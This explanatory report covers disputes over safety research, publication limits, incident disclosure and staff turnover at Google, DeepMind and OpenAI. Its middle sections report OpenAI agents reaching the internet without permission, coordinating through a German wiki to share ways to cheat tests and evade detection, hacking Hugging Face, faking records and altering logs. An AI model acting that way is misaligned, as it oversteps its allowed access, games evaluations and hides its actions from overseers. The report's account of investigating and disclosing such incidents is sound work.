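Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she didn't think her exit was just about the paper. She had complained for years about how Google treated women and Black employees, and days before she left, she urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody acted on them. BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* described an earlier conflict with Waymo, Google's sister company, over the team's plan to test whether Waymo's self-driving system detected pedestrians of different skin tones equally well.

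Gebru and her coauthors still presented the paper at an academic conference, and it became a standard reference in AI ethics, according to AIWI.

### Mitchell's dismissal and the departures that followed

Mitchell had publicly criticised the "sensitive topics" review as a step towards censorship, and she blamed racism and sexism for Gebru's dismissal. In January 2021 she used automated software to search her emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google locked her out of its network, saying its security system had detected her removing large amounts of data. It dismissed her on 19 February.

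Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, reported accounts from both Google and Mitchell's union. Google said that Mitchell had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data, in breach of its code of conduct and security policies. The union had said in January that it was concerned Google was retaliating against her for her activism. Both accounts could be true, since Mitchell acknowledged the search and a company may forbid such a search whatever its purpose. Without knowing how Google treated similar cases, it is impossible to judge whether it would have dismissed a less troublesome employee for the same thing.

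By early February, AI News (2021) reported that some high-profile AI experts had left after Gebru's exit. That month Google moved the remaining members of her team under another executive, Marian Croak, and promised changes to its research policies. The move reduced the responsibilities of Samy Bengio, the research manager to whom Gebru and Mitchell had reported. Bengio announced his resignation on 6 April. Gebru regarded him as an ally and believed he had protected her team from other executives.

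According to *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021), Bengio said he was leaving for other opportunities and mentioned neither woman in his farewell email. The reorganisation gave him a plausible reason to leave whatever he thought of the paper, so it would be a mistake to count his departure as a protest resignation. Still, within about four months of the disagreement over the paper, a small team had lost both its leaders and the manager above them had announced he was leaving.

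### Brundage's reasons for leaving OpenAI

Miles Brundage left OpenAI on much better terms in October 2024. He had spent more than six years there and was advising its executives and board on their readiness for AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave several reasons and said he found it hard to rank them.

Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons. He said the company had become so prominent, and its output was reviewed from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He had not always agreed with how OpenAI reviewed publications, but he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of the policy. Still, he wrote that for him "the constraints have become too much". He did not say that OpenAI had blocked a particular paper.

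He also wanted to be more independent. He wrote that people rightly question policy proposals from AI company employees and often dismiss the industry's warnings about rapid progress as hype. A more generous publication policy would not have solved that problem. Finally, he had already told OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do. OpenAI divided his team among other groups when he left.

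Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* later gave the publishing limits as Brundage's reason for leaving, which makes his departure look simpler than it was. He also praised OpenAI and recommended it as a place to work. He hoped to keep influencing AI policy, so he may have been tactful, and his public criticism of OpenAI later became sharper. But he may just as easily have changed his mind as the technology advanced.

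His case shows how review can drive someone out without any single act of suppression. If five reviewers each make a small, sensible request, addressing them all can take months. A researcher who works on fast-moving policy questions may then find it easier to leave and publish elsewhere.

### OpenAI's economists

Tom Cunningham resigned from OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025, and at least one other member left in the same period. Neither was on a safety team, but their work included measuring job loss, a possible harm of AI.

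eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) relayed a report in the magazine *WIRED*, as Gizmodo did, so the two articles amount to one piece of evidence. According to *WIRED*'s sources, Cunningham wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Unnamed insiders said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish on problems such as job losses, and preferred results like its finding that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

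Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo. Lehane had made his name in political damage control. An executive responsible for the company's public standing therefore oversaw the people who measured its effects on employment. This creates a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that Lehane changed or stopped a study.

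OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team did rigorous work on AI's benefits and the disruption it might cause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff after Cunningham left that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects. He added that because the company itself puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes".

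Kwon's argument is sensible if it means that a company that finds its product will put people out of work should act on the finding as well as publish it. But the same argument can justify withholding a bad result until the company has a remedy to announce, which may take years.

OpenAI has since published work on jobs. According to Morningstar, its economists estimated in April 2026 that 18 per cent of American jobs faced a relatively higher near-term risk of elimination, but argued that even these were more likely to be reorganised or to expand than to be lost outright. *The "How" and "Why"*, a post on the OpenAI economic research team's priorities, lists layoffs and the distribution of economic power among the team's subjects. The company also invited outside economists to apply for support in 2026, though it said it would judge proposals partly on their fit with the programme's priorities.

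So OpenAI did not forbid research on job losses. Cunningham complained of pressure to serve the company's interests, and a reassuring study is consistent with both his account and OpenAI's. A list of the studies the team proposed and later dropped would be more informative, especially if it included the reasons.

### Stricter rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former scientists there, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) added that Google DeepMind now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

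Google has a clear commercial reason to limit what it publishes. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI used it to build GPT. One current researcher told the newspaper they could not imagine Google releasing such a paper now. According to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, a former researcher thought the company had come to care more about products than about sharing results for the public good.

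Researchers said that Google DeepMind had held back work showing its own models performing worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Withholding a breakthrough like the transformer would be ordinary trade secrecy, but rivals can copy little from a finding that a model does badly on a test. Customers and outside safety researchers could use such findings, and they lose access to them whether the company is trying to stay competitive or avoid embarrassment.

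A rule about "strategic" papers can also apply to safety research that nobody finds embarrassing. For example, a method for understanding how a model reaches its answers might help a competitor train a better model. Reviewers would then have a commercial reason to delay the paper, even though other companies could use it to make their models safer. Google DeepMind does not publish a list of delayed papers, so how often this happens is unknown.

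Google's priorities kept becoming more commercial, though the evidence from 2026 is more about what researchers work on than what they may publish. In July the *Financial Times* reported an overhaul of Google DeepMind's research strategy. Within the previous year, Google had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original papers on AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

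### Why safety researchers might leave over publication

Safety researchers may have more reason than their colleagues to resign when a company restricts publishing. This is an inference from the nature of their work and from a few cases, because nobody has published figures comparing the two groups.

A better way to detect deception in a model does the most good when every company uses it, unlike a better training method, which profits a company partly because its rivals don't have it. Someone who took a safety job to reduce the danger from AI in general will therefore think that blocking a paper defeats much of the work's purpose, even if the employer applies the method to its own models. Researchers who resign may still be unable to publish the blocked paper, because confidentiality agreements can still cover it, but they can publish later work.

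Publishing also matters to researchers' careers, because universities and other laboratories judge candidates largely by their papers. Google had recruited leading scientists with promises of research freedom, according to the Reuters report quoted in Mind Matters' *Another AI Ethics Head at Google Gets Fired Over Diversity Issues* (2021). People who joined on those terms could reasonably feel that stricter review had changed the job they accepted.

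Like safety researchers, capabilities researchers need publications, and a six-month hold on strategic papers probably affects them more often. Companies also like to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, so many safety researchers may have less trouble with review than the people who design the models. Researchers whose results are unflattering to their own employer, as Gebru's were, are probably the most likely to resign. Of the departing staff, Brundage said most clearly that he wanted more freedom to publish, but he worked on policy and had other reasons to leave.

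## Disputes over reporting incidents and talking to outside evaluators

### Why companies and staff disagree about timing

Withholding an incident report is more likely to cause immediate harm than withholding a research paper, because the incident may have victims who don't yet know about it. If a company's AI agents find and use another firm's passwords, that firm needs to change them and look for damage as soon as possible. An early warning also lets other AI companies search their own records for similar behaviour. In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

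The main argument for waiting is that first accounts are usually incomplete. When OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the breach, it called its findings preliminary and said it was sharing them to help defenders. Executives at other AI companies wanted more detail. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report when its review was complete but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The report came out on 26 August, together with one by outside investigators. By then the investigators knew that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. In a letter to Sam Altman, the Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the incident was far larger than OpenAI's first disclosures suggested.

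Nobody could have counted those agents in a day, but a company can tell a victim what it knows within hours, send a regulator a short notice within days, and publish a full account weeks later. The need to investigate is a good reason to delay the full account but not to delay telling the victim.

Disclosure also brings legal trouble. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote that the company might have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy, and asked it to preserve all potentially relevant documents. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so its lawyers had ordinary reasons to check every statement and limit the investigation to that incident. A safety researcher would want to know whether the agents had behaved this way before, which would require a wider investigation.

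### Reporting deadlines and whether they applied

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives large AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if they believe there is an imminent threat of death or injury, according to CalMatters (2025). The period starts when the company discovers the incident. The report can be short, but it must give the date, a plain description and the reasons the incident qualifies, and say whether the company was using the model internally, according to the law firm Goodwin's guide, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

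OpenAI's 2026 incidents probably fell outside most of the law's definitions. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control counts only if it leads to injury or death. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but an analysis for the California State Assembly puts the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

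The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The Hugging Face breach comes closest to meeting it because, according to Casar, investigators found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs. But the deception must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the company makes the first judgement on whether it does. Even if OpenAI had filed a report, the public might have learned little from it. California will send its legislature an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

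New York's RAISE Act has a tighter reporting deadline of 72 hours after a company determines that an incident has occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so it did not cover any of these incidents.

The European Union's AI Act was more likely to apply. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents involving their most capable general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, gave the deadline as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed also sets a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, pointed out that the code has no deadline that clearly fits agents posting messages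 on a stranger's website.

An experimental model that OpenAI used only internally did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face breach, and European reporting rules may not cover such a model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, played a smaller part in the attack, so this argument would not exempt the whole incident.

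When a deadline does apply, the company has a good deal of influence over when it starts. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff first assess whether an event is a safety incident, then investigate it and analyse whether the law requires a report. Suppose a 15-day limit had covered the agents' activity in the summer of 2026. If the period had begun on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to a test, it would have ended on 12 July, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face. If it had begun on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to that attack, it would have ended on 4 August.

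### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

The Hugging Face dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Reuters revealed the use of a German website in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter). The dates for the government websites are those of the *New York Times* reports that *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) cites in criticizing OpenAI.

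| Date in 2026 | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents begin using DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, as a message board | Seetharaman and Satter |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices some of this at around the same time | OpenAI's technical report |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test can continue | OpenAI's technical report |
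| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal system, and shut it down | OpenAI's technical report |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | OpenAI's technical report |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI's technical report |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI's technical report |
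| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | OpenAI's technical report |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | OpenAI |
| 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters reveal the wiki incident, which OpenAI then confirms | Nolan |
| 23 September | The *New York Times* reports a breach of an Australian Medicare site | Turner and colleagues |
| 25 September | The *New York Times* reports agents' activity on US government sites | Turner and colleagues |

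OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the intrusion and told the public the next day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* counted ten days from the intrusion. By the dates in OpenAI's report, it was nine days, and for nearly all of them OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible. Hugging Face had meanwhile reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

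Turner, Scorah and Koch, who work with AI whistleblowers or have worked at a frontier lab, stressed that OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI did disclose it second, but this does not show that the company was hiding anything, because it says it learned of its own role only on 20 July. Outsiders cannot verify that date. According to Casar, the outside investigators could examine events only up to 13 July.

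OpenAI's earlier silence is harder to defend. An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, almost two months before the announcement, and responders saw worrying activity again in June and July. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It said that by early July its incident response leaders had not understood that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. If so, people at OpenAI already had the information that could have prevented the attack, but it had not reached those who could act on it.

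The German wiki is a clearer case of late disclosure. In late August, outside researchers found the agents' messages, estimated at 15,000 to nearly 20,000. The agents had shared ways to cheat on tests and avoid detection. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks and had kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at such incidents but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Nolan noted that the company did not say what it had known or when.

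OpenAI said it had classed the two events differently. It had historically treated misalignment as a research question to discuss in publications such as system cards, SiliconANGLE reported. It handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because the breach had affected two companies' security. This explanation is believable, because research findings often take months to publish, while security teams expect to warn victims at once. But the wiki had a human moderator, who began deleting the agents' pages in June, so OpenAI had someone it could have notified. OpenAI later conceded that it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*.

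OpenAI had also missed a chance to mention the wiki to Congress. On 10 August, Casar asked how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission. The company's reply of 31 August referred in a footnote to "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them, according to Casar. If Reuters' sources were right, OpenAI officials already knew about the wiki by then. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report on the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when. OpenAI may have told European regulators what it had not told Congress, or it may have filed the report after Reuters published its story.

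On 9 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites* that independent investigators had found similar messages elsewhere. A week later, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary set of rules for future disclosures. The reports about the Australian Medicare site and US government sites came later that month.

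By September, OpenAI was reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations affected, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The rush of disclosures that month may therefore reflect old incidents found in the review rather than growing secrecy. For the government sites, it matters whether OpenAI was slow to notice the activity or slow to report it after noticing. Turner, Scorah and Koch quoted Altman's response to criticism of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked", which leaves both possibilities open.

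### The limits on outside investigators

METR investigated the Hugging Face breach with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI announced their involvement on 29 July and said the two organisations would publish the terms of their engagement along with their findings. Casar described those terms as six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators", who did not see everything the models had written. They could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' first messages in May and what the agents did inside OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

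The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) described a narrower inquiry. In a letter to OpenAI, the office cited the *New York Times* and said the company had dictated the terms and allowed access to data on only one week of the operation. The two letters give different lengths for the period, and both come from politicians critical of OpenAI. But METR itself called the investigation brief and listed "whether this was part of a broader pattern" as an open question.

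OpenAI had good reasons to set some limits, since the records described an unreleased model and contained stolen credentials, some belonging to other companies. But the limits put employees who worked with METR in an awkward position. An investigator who wanted to know whether the agents had done this before needed information from outside the agreed dates, and would naturally ask the employee already helping with the investigation.

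### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

OpenAI said on 1 October that it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI to study monitorability. He helped write OpenAI's safety strategy and investigated why the company's Astra models were harder to monitor than earlier ones. During the Hugging Face investigation, he was METR's technical point of contact.

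Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. At OpenAI he tested whether models were aligned and worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He also led an effort to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable.

Jasmine Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI she co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. A petition that popularised the term gathered 394 signatures from OpenAI employees.

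The three give different accounts of why OpenAI said it was dismissing them. Korbak says the company told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR. He says nobody specified what he had said or when, and he received nothing in writing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which Korbak described being called into a meeting with the head of safety, who told him the company no longer trusted him. He said a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

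Balesni says he heard in his exit call that OpenAI had lost trust in him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to suggest that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.

Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department didn't. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own. She opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access.

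On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond the mandates of their jobs. Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies for the METR investigation while the company was still developing them. Balesni had told his managers about his work with other companies, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and understood that senior staff supported him.

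They also responded to rumours. On 1 September *The Information* had published an article about a design that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. The three said they had not leaked the information and did not know who had, and that the article had damaged their efforts to limit such designs across the industry. They had also heard an allegation about a shared memo for the board, but said nobody had raised the allegation with them before they left.

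The former employees ended their letter by asking OpenAI to keep its promise of continuing access for outside evaluators, to preserve monitorability, and to let safety staff speak openly with outside experts under clear written rules. They feared that the company would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

OpenAI rejected their account. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in a statement on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to Chan, the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once. It also gave NPR an internal memo from an unnamed research leader, which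 it said staff had received on 7 October, the day before the letter came out. The leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

### What is known about the dismissals

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and accused them of mishandling information. Korbak's role with METR and the limits on METR's access are also on record. These facts do not establish whether anyone broke a rule.

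The dismissed employees' accounts of the exit conversations and OpenAI's claim of repeated violations each come from one side only. The company's public statements are also hard to reconcile. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini. It told NPR, in NPR's paraphrase, that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that some of it involved such work. METR declined to comment to NPR.

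By 9 October OpenAI had not publicly given a specific example of a violation. Balesni invited the company to send the three its concerns in writing, but predicted that it would not do so, saying the dismissals were a pretext. OpenAI's refusal to give details in public is weak evidence of a pretext, because employers often keep quiet about dismissals to protect staff privacy or prepare for a lawsuit. Describing a breach could also reveal the information the company was trying to protect.

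Someone with access to OpenAI's records could check some of these claims more easily than others. IT records should show whether Wang asked for her access to be removed, and when she opened and reported the message. Balesni's emails should show which managers knew about his outside work and what he removed from documents. Korbak's case is harder to check because it also depends on what the rules allowed on the day he sent his messages to METR. It would also help to know whether other staff had shared similar information and kept their jobs.

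### How ordinary work can become a violation

Suppose an investigator asks an OpenAI employee why an agent behaved in a certain way. To answer usefully, the employee may have to explain how the company trained the model, or mention that another model did the same thing in May. The company has approved the investigation, but it may never have approved sharing those details. The employee can answer at once or ask for permission first, but if the investigator has six days of access, a two-day wait would use up a third of that time.

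An informal approval may not protect the employee later. A manager who says "help them with whatever they need" may mean technical questions about one incident, while the employee hears permission to discuss related ones. If the company's security staff review the messages two months later, they will compare them with the written policy and may not know about the conversation. The employee may have broken the rule in good faith. This would reconcile OpenAI's insistence that its policies were clear with the researchers' belief that they had worked within the norms of the time, but there is no proof that this happened.

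Lawyers can unintentionally make the problem worse. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company used outside lawyers, and experts hired to assist them, to respond to the breach. Companies often organise investigations this way so that the findings count as confidential legal advice, which opponents in court usually cannot demand to see. Sharing the findings with an outsider can weaken that protection. A lawyer may therefore treat a technical explanation that a safety researcher considers routine as a serious disclosure, especially when state attorneys general have already asked about possible violations.

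OpenAI's position also has merit. Someone investigating a security breach handles unusually sensitive material, and being the point of contact does not entitle anyone to share all of it. Good intentions do not excuse sending an evaluator credentials or unrelated trade secrets. But the company is in the best position to prevent misunderstandings. Before an investigation starts, it can write down which subjects and dates are open for discussion and name a person who can quickly approve exceptions. OpenAI's case would be strong if it did this and Korbak ignored it. If it was still making the rules as the work went on, as the letter says, it would be unfair to dismiss him for misjudging what they would be.

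Wang's account of her dismissal concerns an inbox and a failure by the IT department, and she does not say that OpenAI gave contact with an outside evaluator as the reason. It would therefore be wrong to describe all three dismissals as punishment for talking to METR, although Wang told colleagues that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups.

### Whether late disclosure drives people out

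The three researchers' letter does not support the account, suggested by the events of September 2026, that OpenAI hid incidents and got rid of safety staff who objected. It contains no evidence that the researchers had pressed for earlier disclosure or that OpenAI dismissed them because of it. They did not mention the German wiki or complain that OpenAI had been slow to report the Hugging Face breach. They described the Hugging Face investigation and the company's work with outside auditors that summer as among their proudest achievements.

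The best evidence of an internal dispute over disclosure is Reuters' report that investigators wanted a wider inquiry. Korbak and Balesni worked on the Hugging Face investigation, so they could have been among them, but Reuters' sources were anonymous and its report named neither man. Even if they had argued for a wider inquiry, OpenAI might have dismissed them for another reason.

The resignations that autumn do not provide much support either. According to NPR, the Hugging Face breach contributed to Jacob Coxon's decision to leave Anthropic, but he was alarmed by what the agents had done, and Anthropic was not the company that had to disclose the breach. David Robinson complained mainly about OpenAI's pace and culture.

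Late disclosure could still lead to departures indirectly. When a company keeps an incident quiet, employees who think the public should know may talk to journalists. The company may then search staff messages for the source and find other breaches of its rules. The researchers' denial that they were behind the article in *The Information* suggests that some colleagues suspected them of leaking. But that article was about a model's design, so a leak inquiry prompted by it would not connect the dismissals to a hidden incident. The date and cause of OpenAI's investigation into the three would be much better evidence than the order in which the stories appeared.

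## How many safety staff leave, and how much disputes explain

### Why public cases cannot supply a turnover rate

A group's turnover rate is the number of people who leave during a period divided by the group's average headcount in that period. If a team has 40 members in January and 60 in December, and ten people leave during the year, its turnover is ten divided by 50, or 20 per cent. Ten departures from a department of 500 would be only 2 per cent, though they might get as much press coverage.

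Frontier labs rarely publish how many safety staff they employ, so outsiders usually can't calculate what share leave. Outsiders also miss some departures, because someone who resigns quietly may only update a LinkedIn profile, and some former employees have had a legal reason to stay silent. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company or even admitting that the agreement existed, according to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a forum post that collected press reports.

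Protest resignations are much easier to see than other departures. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development (Huamani 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). But Coxon was never on a safety team, so his departure doesn't count toward the turnover of safety staff.

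Even someone with full access to staff records would have to decide who counts as safety staff. When OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in early 2026, it moved the team's seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That decision caused seven departures from the team but none from the company. The Preparedness team is even harder to count because the *Financial Times* and OpenAI disagree about whether it still exists, as Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

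### Kokotajlo's count

The best-known estimate comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024. That August, he told Fortune that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety (keeping future, very capable systems under control), and that only about 16 were left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) named eight of those who had gone, in addition to Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

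If nobody joined in the meantime, 14 of the original 30 people left, or 47 per cent. The turnover rate is higher, at 61 per cent, because it divides departures by the average headcount, which was 23. The table shows how the rate changes under other assumptions, using numbers of hires, transfers and additional staff invented for illustration.

| Assumption | Leavers | Average headcount | Turnover |
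|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody joined | 14 | 23 | 61% |
| The 16 are all from the original 30, and six new people joined | 14 | 26 | 54% |
| The 16 include six new people | 20 | 23 | 87% |
| Four of the 14 moved to other teams and still work on AGI safety | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| "Safety staff" also includes 70 people working on current models, none of whom left | 14 | 93 | 15% |

New hires could make the departure rate higher or lower, depending on what Kokotajlo meant. If he meant that 16 of the original 30 remained, which is the more natural reading of Goldman's wording, any new colleagues made the team larger and the rate lower. If he meant that 16 people in total were then working on AGI safety, every new hire among them implies one more departure. It is also unclear whether the 16 include people who stayed at OpenAI but, according to Kokotajlo, moved to other teams where they could do similar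 work. The estimate leaves out other OpenAI staff who, as Goldman noted, were working on the safety of its existing models.

Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI and had left four months earlier, though he still had friends working on AGI safety there. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record but gave no headcount. Others then repeated his estimate less precisely. In October, Fortune wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, which sounds like a much larger group than 30 specialists.

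Nobody seems to have published a later count of a safety team's size before and after a wave of exits. Journalists have mostly counted leaders. In July 2026 Gizmodo published a timeline that included Leike, Miles Brundage, Joshua Achiam and Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's safety research on mental health. Leaders' departures are hard to hide, but they don't show how much a team has shrunk, because everyone else may have stayed.

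### Company-wide comparisons

Company-wide turnover gives a rough idea of how many people would leave without a safety dispute. In November 2023, most OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Sam Altman, whom the board had just fired. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* reports that 41 of the 702 signers, about 6 per cent, had left by September 2024, based on public employment records checked by the data company Live Data Technologies.

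This method misses many of the people who matter most to this question. Gizmodo found that six people who later left were missing from an early copy of the letter, including Leike, Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner. OpenAI had about 770 employees at the time, so about 68 did not sign. If those six never signed, at least 9 per cent of the non-signers left, not counting anyone less well known.

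SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, found from LinkedIn profiles that 80 per cent of employees at Anthropic were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the hiring dates as 2021 to early 2023, so the figures cannot reflect the disputes of 2026. If people left at a steady rate, OpenAI lost about 18 per cent of this group a year and Anthropic about 11 per cent. SignalFire (2026) put annual attrition among engineers at 12 large technology companies at about 9 per cent.

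Other comparisons count how many people a company hires for each one who leaves. In 2025, SignalFire's ratio for engineers was 2.68 at Anthropic and 2.18 at OpenAI, according to OODA Loop. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the British company Zeki Data found ratios of 22 at Anthropic and 5.7 at OpenAI for the same year. Zeki used public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, and left out managers. Different job categories may explain part of the gap, but the two estimates for Anthropic differ by a factor of eight, so neither deserves much confidence. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also cautioned that OpenAI and Anthropic were too small and too young for their retention to be assessed easily.

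The ratio of hires to leavers depends on hiring as much as on leaving, but Zeki's growth figures can be used to convert it roughly into a turnover rate. If Anthropic starts a year with 100 researchers and engineers and grows by 152 per cent, its average annual rate since 2022, it gains 152 people. With 22 hires for every leaver, headcount grows by 21 for each person who leaves, so about seven people leave that year. Dividing by the average headcount of 176 gives a turnover of 4 per cent. The same calculation for OpenAI, which grew by 97 per cent a year, gives 14 per cent.

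None of these figures separates safety staff from other staff, but they give a baseline for Kokotajlo's count. At 18 per cent a year, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months. OpenAI's AGI safety group lost about 14 over roughly that period. Ordinary turnover therefore leaves about ten departures unexplained, and disputes are only one possible explanation.

### Other reasons people leave

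Rival companies pay very large sums for AI researchers. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg personally made offers to leading staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei declined to match Meta's highest salaries. Most of these offers were probably for people who make models more capable, but many safety researchers have the same skills. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse (Fortune, 2025). A safety researcher who makes that move may prefer Anthropic's approach to risk, its shares, or both, so the choice of employer is weak evidence of motive.

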